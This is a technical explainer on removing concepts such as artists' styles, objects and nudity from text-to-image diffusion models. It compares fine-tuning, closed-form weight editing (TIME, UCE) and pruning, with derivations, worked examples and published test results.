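# Removing concepts from diffusion models by closed-form weight editing and pruning

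## What does it mean to remove a concept from a diffusion model?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description by removing noise in many small steps. Developers train such models on large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models learn the styles of living artists, the likenesses of real people and sexually explicit material. Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a target concept, which can be a style, an object, a person or a kind of content.

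The direct way to remove a concept from a diffusion model is to delete the unwanted images from the training data and train again. The developers of Stable Diffusion, the open model that most erasure research edits, did this for version 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, the filtered model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Changing the finished model takes far less compute. Closed-form editing does this by computing new weights from a formula, and pruning does it by setting selected weights to zero. Neither uses gradient training, unlike fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train the model on a loss designed to remove the concept.

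### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can rebuild the image from it. All the diffusion work happens on the latent. During training, the developer mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a latent, more or less of it depending on a time step $t$, and the network learns to predict that noise:

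$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the encoded prompt and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current latent, the sampling program subtracts some of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. After a number of steps, often 50, the decoder turns the result into pixels in a single pass.

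In practice the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,[\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pulls the image. One of the main fine-tuning methods works by reversing its sign.

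### From prompt to image

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a vector, the text embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the encoder from CLIP, a model that scores how well images and captions match, and each embedding has 768 numbers. The embeddings then enter the denoising network, a U-Net, which shrinks the latent through several resolutions and enlarges it again. The U-Net contains transformer blocks. *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* (2024) describes a block as a self-attention layer, in which parts of the image exchange information, followed by a cross-attention layer and then a feed-forward layer.

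Cross-attention is where the text reaches the picture. Rombach and colleagues' formula for it is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ holds the image features, $\tau(y)$ holds the text embeddings of the prompt $y$, and $d$ is a scaling constant, the length of the key vectors. Each image position supplies a query and each token supplies a key and a value. The product $QK^T$ scores every position against every token, and the softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to one. The layer's output at that position is the weighted mix of the values. With the prompt "olive trees in the style of Van Gogh", the keys settle how strongly each patch of the image responds to "Gogh", and the values settle what that response adds to the patch.

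Closed-form edits usually change the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which are convenient because they are linear maps and their input, the text embedding, stays the same at every denoising step. A single edit to what $W_V$ returns for the embedding of "Van Gogh" therefore applies at every image position and every step.

The feed-forward layer comes next in the block. It has no access to the prompt and works on each image position separately, after cross-attention has already blended the text in. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, write it as two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

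$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z_{\text{out}} = W_2\,h$$

An entry of $h$ becomes large when the incoming features contain a particular pattern, and the layer then adds the matching column of $W_2$ to the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these layers, and pruning usually targets their second matrix.

However, a concept is represented in more than one kind of layer. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled the results with a classifier, and trained linear probes to predict the label from the network's internal activations. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. Steering two to four of those self-attention layers also changed the gender, age or race of the people in the output, so the information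 there affects the image. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car and found that cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed whether or not it did. Editing cross-attention can therefore stop a concept's name from producing its picture while leaving in place much of what the model uses to draw it.

### The base models

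Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share one architecture, and most published erasure results come from them. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL, which keeps the U-Net and cross-attention but adds a second text encoder. It also feeds in a single vector summarizing the whole prompt through a separate route, which editing the key and value matrices does not change.

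Stable Diffusion 3 changed this design. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the network is not ideal. They replaced the U-Net with a transformer in which text and image tokens have separate weights but share one attention operation, called joint attention. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, takes the same approach. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe blocks with separate text and image weights, followed by 38 blocks in which the two kinds of token share weights. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading image models now use the Stable Diffusion 3 design.

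| Model | Denoising network | How the prompt enters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | U-Net, 860 million parameters | Cross-attention, one text encoder, 768 numbers per token |
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net, 2.6 billion parameters | Cross-attention, two text encoders, 2,048 numbers per token, plus a summary vector |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Transformer, up to 8 billion parameters | Joint attention |
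| FLUX.1 | Transformer, 12 billion parameters in the Kontext [dev] version | Joint attention |

Joint attention affects weight editing because it updates the text vectors in each block with information from the image. After the first block, there is no fixed embedding for a closed-form formula to take as input.

### Two goals, one of them hard to pin down

In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) state that the aim of erasure is for the changed model to stop producing the target concept and still produce normal images as well as before.

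Even suppressing the target takes some judgement. Gandikota and colleagues found that their method sometimes removed only the distinctive parts of an object, such as the crosses on a church or the ribs of a parachute, and left a recognisable building or canopy. A concept may also cover more than its name. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) argues that methods based on a single keyword overfit to it, and instead trains on a range of prompts that reliably evoke the concept. Still, a person or a detector can look at an image and decide whether it contains a church.

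Leaving everything else alone is harder to define. In ordinary machine unlearning, where the task is to make a model forget particular training examples, the data split into examples to forget and examples to keep. Retraining on only the examples to keep, which Fan and colleagues call the gold standard, gives a reference model. A painter's style doesn't allow such a split. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a model may have learned a visual concept from a large and unknown part of its training set. Even if researchers knew which images to leave out, most could not afford to retrain, and Fan and colleagues skipped the comparison for Stable Diffusion because of its cost. Without a reference model, researchers have no agreed answer to what a correctly edited model should draw when the prompt asks for a concept similar to the target.

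Neighbouring concepts make removal hard to define. If a developer removes Van Gogh, should a Monet look exactly as it did? Should a swirling night sky by no named artist? A concept that should survive the edit is called a benign concept, and there is no complete list of these. An editor can list some in a preserve set, which the edit must explicitly leave unchanged, and a tester can check some others. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the effect of erasure on non-target concepts as under-studied, and give the example that erasing Van Gogh might damage other Impressionists.

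### Removal by fine-tuning

The three fine-tuning methods usually used for comparison differ in what they train the model to generate in place of the target concept.

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs only the target's name. It aims for a model in which an image becomes less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept. In terms of noise predictions, this means training the new model so that

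$$\epsilon^{\text{new}}_{\text{with}} \;\to\; \epsilon^{\text{old}}_{\text{without}} - \eta\,[\epsilon^{\text{old}}_{\text{with}} - \epsilon^{\text{old}}_{\text{without}}]$$

where the prompt is the target's name, "old" marks the original model, whose weights stay frozen, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. The bracket is the one from classifier-free guidance, now with a minus sign. At each training step the current model produces a half-finished image of the concept, the frozen model predicts the noise in it with and without the prompt, and the new model learns the combination that points away from the concept. Training takes 1,000 such steps.

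One version of ESD, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention layers, and the other, ESD-u, trains only the remaining layers. When the target was Van Gogh, ESD-u also removed traces of his style from other artists' pictures, while ESD-x acted mainly when the prompt named him. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in response to prompts that never mention it. A higher strength $\eta$ removes more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. With $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered the accuracy of ordinary object images by 7%. With $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

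Concept Ablation gives the model something definite to draw instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ask the user to supply an anchor concept, a harmless and usually broader one: "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, "painting" for Van Gogh. They collect 200 prompts that contain the anchor, generate 1,000 images from them, and then write the target's name into the same prompts. The main version of the loss is

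$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big[w_t\,\|\,\text{sg}[\hat\Phi(x_t, c, t)] - \hat\Phi(x_t, c^*, t)\,\|\big]$$

where $\hat\Phi$ is the network in training, $x_t$ is an anchor image with noise mixed in, $c$ is the anchor prompt, $c^*$ is the target prompt and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the time step. The marker sg (stop-gradient) tells the optimiser to treat the anchor's prediction as fixed, so only the response to "Grumpy Cat" moves. Because that name contains the word "cat", the full loss also includes ordinary training on the anchor images, which keeps cats from drifting. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept. Kumari and colleagues also tried the crude alternative of simply training the model to do badly on the target, and it damaged related concepts.

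They also compared three choices of which weights to train. Training only the text embeddings removed the concept, but it came back when a prompt slightly misspelled the target's name. Training the key and value matrices kept the concept removed despite misspellings, but slightly degraded neighbouring concepts.

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, picks its weights by measurement. Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of the diffusion loss on images of the target, which shows how much each weight matters for those images. They keep the weights whose gradient is at or above the median in size, so about half, and freeze the rest. Then they train the chosen weights on

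$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c)\|_2^2 + \beta\,L_{\text{remain}}$$

where $c$ is the target, $c'$ is some other concept, and $L_{\text{remain}}$ is the normal training loss on images that should survive. The first term ties the target's name to the wrong content. The second, with weight $\beta$, protects the rest. The selection matters: on a small image model, masking weights at random degraded the pictures of classes that were supposed to stay. SalUn asks more of its user than ESD does, since it needs images of the target and of other things too.

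### Formulas, deletions and filters

Like Concept Ablation, closed-form editing redirects a target concept to an anchor, but it applies the redirection to one matrix at a time instead of to the whole network's output. Because the key and value matrices are linear, the best new matrix for a given redirection has an exact solution that can be computed without generating an image. The best-known version is UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023).

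Pruning is closer to SalUn, since it also begins by scoring weights by how much they contribute to the target concept. It then sets the selected weights to zero and makes no further changes, as in Chavhan and colleagues' ConceptPrune. It uses no anchor or replacement content, so the method doesn't specify what the pruned network generates in place of the target.

Kim and Qi's survey has families for fine-tuning and closed-form editing but none for pruning, which reflects how much less work there is on pruning. The families also overlap. The closed-form family includes MACE, which adds small trained adapters to its edits, and RECE, which searches for inputs that bring an erased concept back and then edits those away too.

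Unlike these methods, the survey's remaining family, intervention during generation, leaves the weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion, for instance, steers the guidance signal away from unsafe content at each denoising step, and other systems rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model. Filters act after the image is generated. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a checker that replaced unsafe images with a black square. Such measures are quick to install and cannot permanently harm the model's other abilities, but anyone who has the weights and the code can switch them off. If the model is openly released, anyone can get both. This weakness matters much less when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users have no access to the weights or the code.

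### How researchers measure the result

The erasure rate is the share of generated images in which a detector does not find the target. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove garbage trucks, generated 500 images from the prompt "an image of a garbage truck", and ran a standard image classifier on them. It recognised a garbage truck in 10.4% of the images, down from 85.4% for the original model, so the erasure rate was 89.6%. An erasure rate should be compared with the original model's, which can already be high. The same classifier recognised only 15.6% of the original model's cassette players, so the unedited model had an erasure rate of 84.4% for them. Papers also use different names and measures. Fan and colleagues call the erasure rate "unlearning accuracy", but Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" is the share of images that still show the concept, so lower is better.

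The same method can score very differently on the same objects when different papers test it. Gandikota and colleagues' own results for ESD average to an erasure rate of 87.4% over ten object classes. Fan and colleagues tested ESD on the same ten classes with the same type of classifier and got 99.4%. For churches, the two rates were 45.8% and 98.6%. A difference of a few points between methods tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

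Retention is how often the edited model still generates benign concepts correctly. Removing garbage trucks from the model lowered the classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes from 77.4% to 51.5%. The average drop across all ten edited models was smaller, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The edits achieved an erasure rate near 90%, but they clearly made the models worse at generating other classes.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is their similarity. A good edit gives high scores on benign prompts and low scores on prompts for the target, since those images should no longer match. Kumari and colleagues also use CLIP accuracy, a more specific test of whether an image lies closer to "Grumpy Cat" or to "cat". Papers scale the CLIP score differently. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the ESD team reports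 0.159 for the original Stable Diffusion, while Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues report 31.3.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A recognition network reduces each image to a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the average and spread of those features. A lower FID is better. On 30,000 COCO captions, Stable Diffusion had an FID of 14.50 against real photographs. After ESD-u removed nudity with $\eta = 1$, the FID was 13.68, an apparent improvement that Gandikota and colleagues attribute to the absence of nudity in COCO.

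That same edited model had lost 7% of its accuracy on ordinary objects, but its CLIP score had fallen only from 0.1592 to 0.1585. FID and the CLIP score are computed over thousands of everyday captions, so a model could lose a particular thing, such as a painter whom no caption mentions, without changing either score. The scores can also fail to reflect differences that people easily see. When Podell and colleagues asked users to pick their favourite among images from four models, users chose the two versions of Stable Diffusion XL a combined 85% of the time and Stable Diffusion 1.5 8% of the time, yet neither FID nor the CLIP score reflected this preference.

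## How does a closed-form edit rewrite a concept in one step?

Cross-attention computes keys and values by multiplying each text embedding by fixed matrices, so a developer can write the goal of an edit as an equation. If $c$ is the embedding of "Van Gogh" and $c^*$ is the embedding of "art", the edited matrix $W$ should satisfy $Wc = W^{\text{old}}c^*$. "Van Gogh" would then produce the keys and values that "art" produced before the edit. Many matrices satisfy this equation, but most would ruin the model's response to other words. To choose among them, closed-form methods define a loss that also penalises unwanted changes, then solve for the matrix that minimises it.

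### TIME's objective and its solution

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, the first method in this family. TIME was designed to change what a model draws by default when a prompt leaves a detail open, not to erase concepts. For example, a model usually draws roses red. To change this, the user supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs the embedding of "roses" in the source with the embedding of "roses" in the destination and discards the embedding of "blue". The destination embedding of "roses" still encodes the colour, because the text encoder computes each token's embedding in the context of the whole prompt.

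Let $c_i$ be the source embeddings and $c_i^*$ their partners, and let $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$ be the output that the old matrix gives for each partner. For every key or value matrix, TIME solves

$$\min_W \;\sum_i \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2$$

The sum measures how far the new matrix's output for each source token is from the desired output. The penalty adds up the squared change in every entry of the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

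This is a least-squares problem. The loss is quadratic in the entries of $W$, so it has a single lowest point, where its derivative is zero:

$$\sum_i (Wc_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^T + \lambda\,(W - W^{\text{old}}) = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the answer:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i^* c_i^T + \lambda W^{\text{old}}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^T + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

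The matrix $v_i^* c_i^T$ maps $c_i$ to a multiple of $v_i^*$ and any input orthogonal to $c_i$ to zero. The left bracket therefore adds the new associations to a scaled copy of the old matrix. The inverse corrects for the lengths of the embeddings and the overlap between them. It always exists because the matrices $c_i c_i^T$ have no negative eigenvalues and adding $\lambda I$ raises every eigenvalue of the sum to at least $\lambda$.

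Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers and so 32 such matrices, which together hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. The objectives for these matrices are independent, so a computer can solve them all in parallel. The bracket that needs inverting contains only text embeddings, so it is the same for all 32 matrices. Orgad and colleagues report that the whole edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

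Tests by Orgad and colleagues showed that an edit can also change neighbouring concepts, a problem later methods try to fix. They made 104 separate edits, such as turning "a dog" into "a green dog". For each edit, they used CLIP to classify images from five related prompts that should follow the edit ("a puppy", "a chihuahua") and five neighbouring prompts that should not ("a cat", "a fox"). The new attribute appeared in 88% of images for the source prompt and 69% for related prompts. On neighbouring prompts, the share of images that kept their normal appearance fell from 90% to 68%. When they made 82 edits at once, that share was 47%.

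### Why a neighbour moves with the target

The reason for the spillover is easier to see in the change to the matrix, $\Delta W = W - W^{\text{old}}$. For an edit to a single token, TIME's solution reduces to

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\;c^T}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}$$

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* that a closed-form update for one token has rank at most one. It can shift the matrix's output in only one direction, here from the target's old output toward the anchor's output, and a second vector determines the size of the shift for each input. For another word with embedding $p$, the size is proportional to the dot product of $p$ and the target's embedding $c$, so the edit also shifts the output for every word whose embedding points partly the same way as $c$.

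An example with two-number embeddings makes this concrete. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that each embedding is its own output. The target is $c = (1, 0)$, the anchor's output is $v^* = (0, 1)$, and a benign neighbour has the embedding $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

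The output for the target is now $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway to the anchor. The neighbour's output has moved from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.3, 1.1)$. This is a shift of $(-0.3, 0.3)$, which is 0.6 times the target's shift of $(-0.5, 0.5)$. That ratio is the dot product of the two embeddings.

In an edit to a single token, changing $\lambda$ cannot make the edit more selective, because it sets the strength for all words together. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the target moves 91% of the way to the anchor, but the neighbour still moves 0.6 times as much. Real edits involve several tokens, but Orgad and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied $\lambda$ on eight validation examples. At $\lambda = 0.1$, their default, 67.8% of images for related prompts followed the edit and 65.4% for neighbouring prompts stayed as they should. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, the figures were 33.1% and 74.5%. *Concept Removal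 for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for closed-form erasure in general, with weak edits leaving traces of the concept and strong ones damaging the images.

### UCE adds a preserve set

TIME's penalty discourages all changes to the matrix equally, whether or not they affect a word that matters. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) lets the editor name the concepts to protect. Let the columns of a matrix $C$ be the targets' embeddings, the columns of $V^*$ the outputs desired for them, and the columns of $P$ the embeddings of the preserve set. The loss that Gandikota and colleagues minimise is then

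$$\|WC - V^*\|_F^2 \;+\; \|(W - W^{\text{old}})\,P\|_F^2$$

The first term is TIME's sum over the targets. The second measures how far the output for each preserved concept has drifted from its old value. Setting the derivative to zero again gives a formula:

$$W = \big(V^* C^T + W^{\text{old}} P P^T\big)\big(C C^T + P P^T\big)^{-1}$$

The left bracket pairs each target concept with its new output and each preserved concept with its old output. A single calculation refits the matrix to both sets of pairs.

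The right bracket may not have an inverse. It adds up one product $c c^T$ for each concept, and each product raises the rank of the sum by at most one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768-dimensional embeddings, so the bracket has no inverse if there are fewer than 768 concepts in total. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by adding 768 artificial entries to the preserve set, one for each coordinate axis of the embedding space.

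These artificial entries also make TIME a special case of UCE. The outer products of the axes add up to the identity matrix. If the editor scales them by $\lambda$ and preserves nothing else, the terms with $P$ become $\lambda W^{\text{old}}$ on the left and $\lambda I$ on the right, giving TIME's solution. TIME's general penalty is therefore equivalent to preserving the axes, which may not correspond to any word.

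Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write UCE with the named concepts and the general penalty as separate parts, each with its own weight:

$$\|WC - V^*\|_F^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \|(W - W^{\text{old}})\,P\|_F^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \|W - W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2$$

When the desired outputs come from anchors, whose embeddings are the columns of $C^*$, then $V^* = W^{\text{old}}C^*$ and the solution is

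$$W = W^{\text{old}}\big(C^* C^T + \lambda_1 P P^T + \lambda_2 I\big)\big(C C^T + \lambda_1 P P^T + \lambda_2 I\big)^{-1}$$

The brackets differ only in their first terms. If each anchor equaled its target, the brackets would cancel and leave the old matrix unchanged.

The earlier example shows how much the preserve set helps. With both weights equal to 1 and the neighbour $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the preserve set, the new matrix is

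$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 1.48 & 1.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 1.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.55 & 0.13\\ 0.45 & 0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

| | No preserve set | Neighbour preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the target, originally (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Share of the way to the anchor | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Output for the neighbour, originally (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 1.10) | (0.44, 0.96) |
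| Neighbour's shift relative to the target's | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The edit erases slightly less and damages the neighbour much less, but the neighbour still moves. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line minimises the total error but need not pass through any of them. Keeping the neighbour exactly in place requires a strict constraint instead of a penalty.

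### The link to language models

UCE also builds on MEMIT, a method that Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed for changing facts in language models, such as making a model state that Michael Jordan plays baseball. MEMIT edits the second matrix of feed-forward layers and treats it as a memory. The input to the matrix, which they call a key, encodes a subject such as "Michael Jordan", and the output encodes what the model has stored about him. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in cross-attention.)

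Meng and colleagues assume that training left the old matrix $W_0$ as the least-squares solution for all the associations it already holds. They then look for the matrix with the smallest total error over old and new associations together. The change is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0 K_1$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the keys to edit, the columns of $M_1$ are the desired outputs, and $R$ is the gap between the desired and current outputs. The matrix $C_0$ summarises the old keys. Nobody has a list of the keys that the model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues run the model on sample text, average $kk^T$ over the keys $k$ that occur, and multiply by a weight, typically 15,000.

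UCE's formula takes the same shape when it gives the change in the matrix instead of the new matrix:

$$\Delta W = \big(V^* - W^{\text{old}}C\big)\,C^T\,\big(P P^T + C C^T\big)^{-1}$$

The preserved concepts do not appear in the left bracket because their desired and current outputs are the same. They affect the edit only through the inverse, where $P P^T$ replaces $C_0$. The update is therefore the same as MEMIT's if the preserve set represents everything the model has learned, and the same as TIME's if the set contains only the coordinate axes. UCE allows either set, or a list of specific names.

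However, this equivalence covers only MEMIT's update to a single layer. The full method runs gradient descent for each fact to find the outputs in $M_1$, then spreads the change over several layers. Editing a diffusion model can skip the gradient descent, because multiplying the anchor's embedding by the old matrix already gives the desired output.

### Choosing what the target becomes

The formula works for any desired output $v^*$, and the choice of $v^*$ determines the kind of edit. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues use the old output for a general word:

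$$v^* = W^{\text{old}}\,c_{\text{art}}$$

An example is Kelly McKernan, one of the artists who sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. When a name has more than one token, the edit aligns its last token with the anchor's last token. The edit makes the same replacement in the key matrix, so "art" determines both the content and where it appears in the image.

In what Gandikota and colleagues call moderation, the target is a sensitive concept such as nudity, and the desired output is the old matrix's response to an empty prompt. This replaces the concept with the generic content that the model produces without a specific prompt. Erasing and moderating differ only in the anchor, and the empty prompt also appears on the project page as an option for erasing artists.

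Debiasing keeps the concept and changes what usually comes with it. For a profession with embedding $c$ and attributes with embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_p$, such as "male" and "female", the desired output is

$$v^* = W^{\text{old}}\,[\,c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p\,]$$

The embedding of "doctor" stays in the sum, so the model should still draw a doctor. The weights $\alpha$ determine how strongly each attribute contributes. No formula gives these weights because they depend on what the model draws, so the algorithm generates test images, classifies them with CLIP, adjusts the weights in proportion to the remaining imbalance and solves for a new matrix. When a profession is within five percentage points of the desired ratio, the algorithm moves it to the preserve set so that later edits disturb it less. Each pass uses the one-step formula, but debiasing takes several passes.

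TIME had handled the same task by changing $\lambda$ for each profession, with values from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to a million for "clerk". Its edits also interfered with each other. For example, making software developers more often female also made CEOs more often female. Gandikota and colleagues measured how far each profession was from an even split between men and women, with zero being perfect balance. Over 35 professions, the average was 0.67 for the original model, 0.44 after TIME and 0.22 after UCE. Adding a preserve set to TIME lowered its average to 0.31, so the preserve set accounts for a good part of UCE's improvement over TIME, and the adjustable weights account for some of the rest.

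These tasks differ only in $v^*$, so one edited model can combine them. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 styles, debiased 35 professions and moderated nudity in a single model.

### UCE's tests on artists

To erase artists' styles, Gandikota and colleagues used the text embedding of each artist's name as a target and put other artists in the preserve set. They compared UCE with the fine-tuning methods ESD-x, Concept Ablation and SDD, which trains a model on its own altered predictions. To measure side effects, they generated pictures in the styles of artists who were in neither the erased set nor the preserve set. They compared each picture with the original model's picture for the same prompt and starting noise using LPIPS, a score that is lower when two images look more alike.

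UCE changed these unlisted artists less than the fine-tuning methods did and kept higher CLIP scores on COCO captions. In the sample images, UCE and ESD-x both removed the chosen styles clearly, while SDD and Concept Ablation removed less as the number of targets grew. These images are the only evidence of removal, because the comparison gives no erasure rate for artists. Gandikota and colleagues also limited the fine-tuning methods to between 700 and 1,000 training steps in total, regardless of the number of artists, because longer training damaged the models or risked overfitting. With 50 artists, that leaves 20 steps or fewer for each one, which probably explains some of the weaker removal.

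In a larger test, they took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and preserved all the rest.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score on COCO | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |

With up to 50 artists removed, the CLIP score and FID stay close to the original model's, but both get much worse well beyond 100. LPIPS rises from the start. The edited models still produce images that match the captions, but these images differ more from the original model's with each group of artists removed.

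To find out how many artists the preserve set needs, Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten artists, varied the number preserved, and measured how much the images changed for 100 artists in neither set. This interference almost disappeared once the preserve set contained about 500 artists, so a large preserve set also protects artists outside it.

The formula suggests why. Preserved embeddings weaken the edit in the directions they share, which also protects unlisted embeddings that point the same way. In the two-number example, an unlisted vector near the neighbour, $(0.5, 0.87)$, shifts 0.50 times as much as the target without a preserve set and 0.25 times as much when the neighbour is preserved. But for $(0.6, -0.8)$, an unlisted vector on the other side of the target, preserving the neighbour raises the relative shift from 0.60 to 0.83. A preserve set of artists is therefore weak evidence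 that an edit will spare anything else.

### UCE's tests on objects and nudity

For the object tests, Gandikota and colleagues repeated the procedure used for ESD, with the same ten classes from a collection called Imagenette. They removed one class at a time, using the embedding of its name, such as "French horn". They left out the preserve set to see how much an edit would disturb other classes without protection.

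| Average over ten edits | Original model | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the removed class still recognised | 78.2% | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Images of the other nine classes recognised | 78.2% | 79.8% | 63.2% |

UCE's erasure rate was 97.4%, against 87.4% for ESD-u. The largest difference was for churches, where the classifier still recognised 54.2% of ESD-u's images and 8.4% of UCE's. UCE removed the whole building, while ESD-u often left it in the image. UCE did worse than ESD-u only on garbage trucks, leaving 14.8% of images recognisable. Removing all ten classes in one edit left 4.0% of their images recognisable and lowered the CLIP score on COCO only from 31.32 to 31.02.

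Without a preserve set, UCE's formula is the same as TIME's, so these results show how well the older formula works with a new kind of target. They can't show that naming concepts to preserve protects objects. They are also an easy test of side effects, because the formula's spillover depends on how similar two embeddings are, and the ten classes, which include a fish, a dog, a golf ball and a parachute, have little in common. A harder test would remove the English springer and then prompt for other spaniels.

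The results for nudity were weaker. On the 4,703 test prompts used for ESD, moderating "nudity" with the empty prompt in UCE reduced the number of images that a nudity detector flagged by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. UCE performed about as well as ESD-x, which also changes only cross-attention. It altered ordinary images less than either version of ESD did. Its LPIPS on COCO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u.

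## Why do such edits disturb concepts they were told to keep?

UCE balances errors on the preserve set against errors on the targets, so its optimal matrix shifts a preserved concept whenever a small shift brings a target much closer to its anchor. This is why the preserved neighbour in the two-number example still moved 0.37 times as far as the target.

### When a preserved concept moves

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues gives a condition under which this must happen. Take one target $c$ with the desired output $v^*$, and let $N = cc^T + PP^T$ be the bracket that UCE inverts. If a preserved embedding $p$ satisfies

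$$c^T N^{-1} p \;\ge\; \rho\; c^T N^{-1} c \qquad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

then

$$\|\Delta W\,p\|_2 \;\ge\; \rho\,\|\Delta W\,c\|_2$$

If a preserved concept resembles the target closely enough, the edit shifts its output by at least the fraction $\rho$ of the target's shift. Resemblance here is a dot product weighted by $N^{-1}$, which gives less weight to directions that many of the listed embeddings share.

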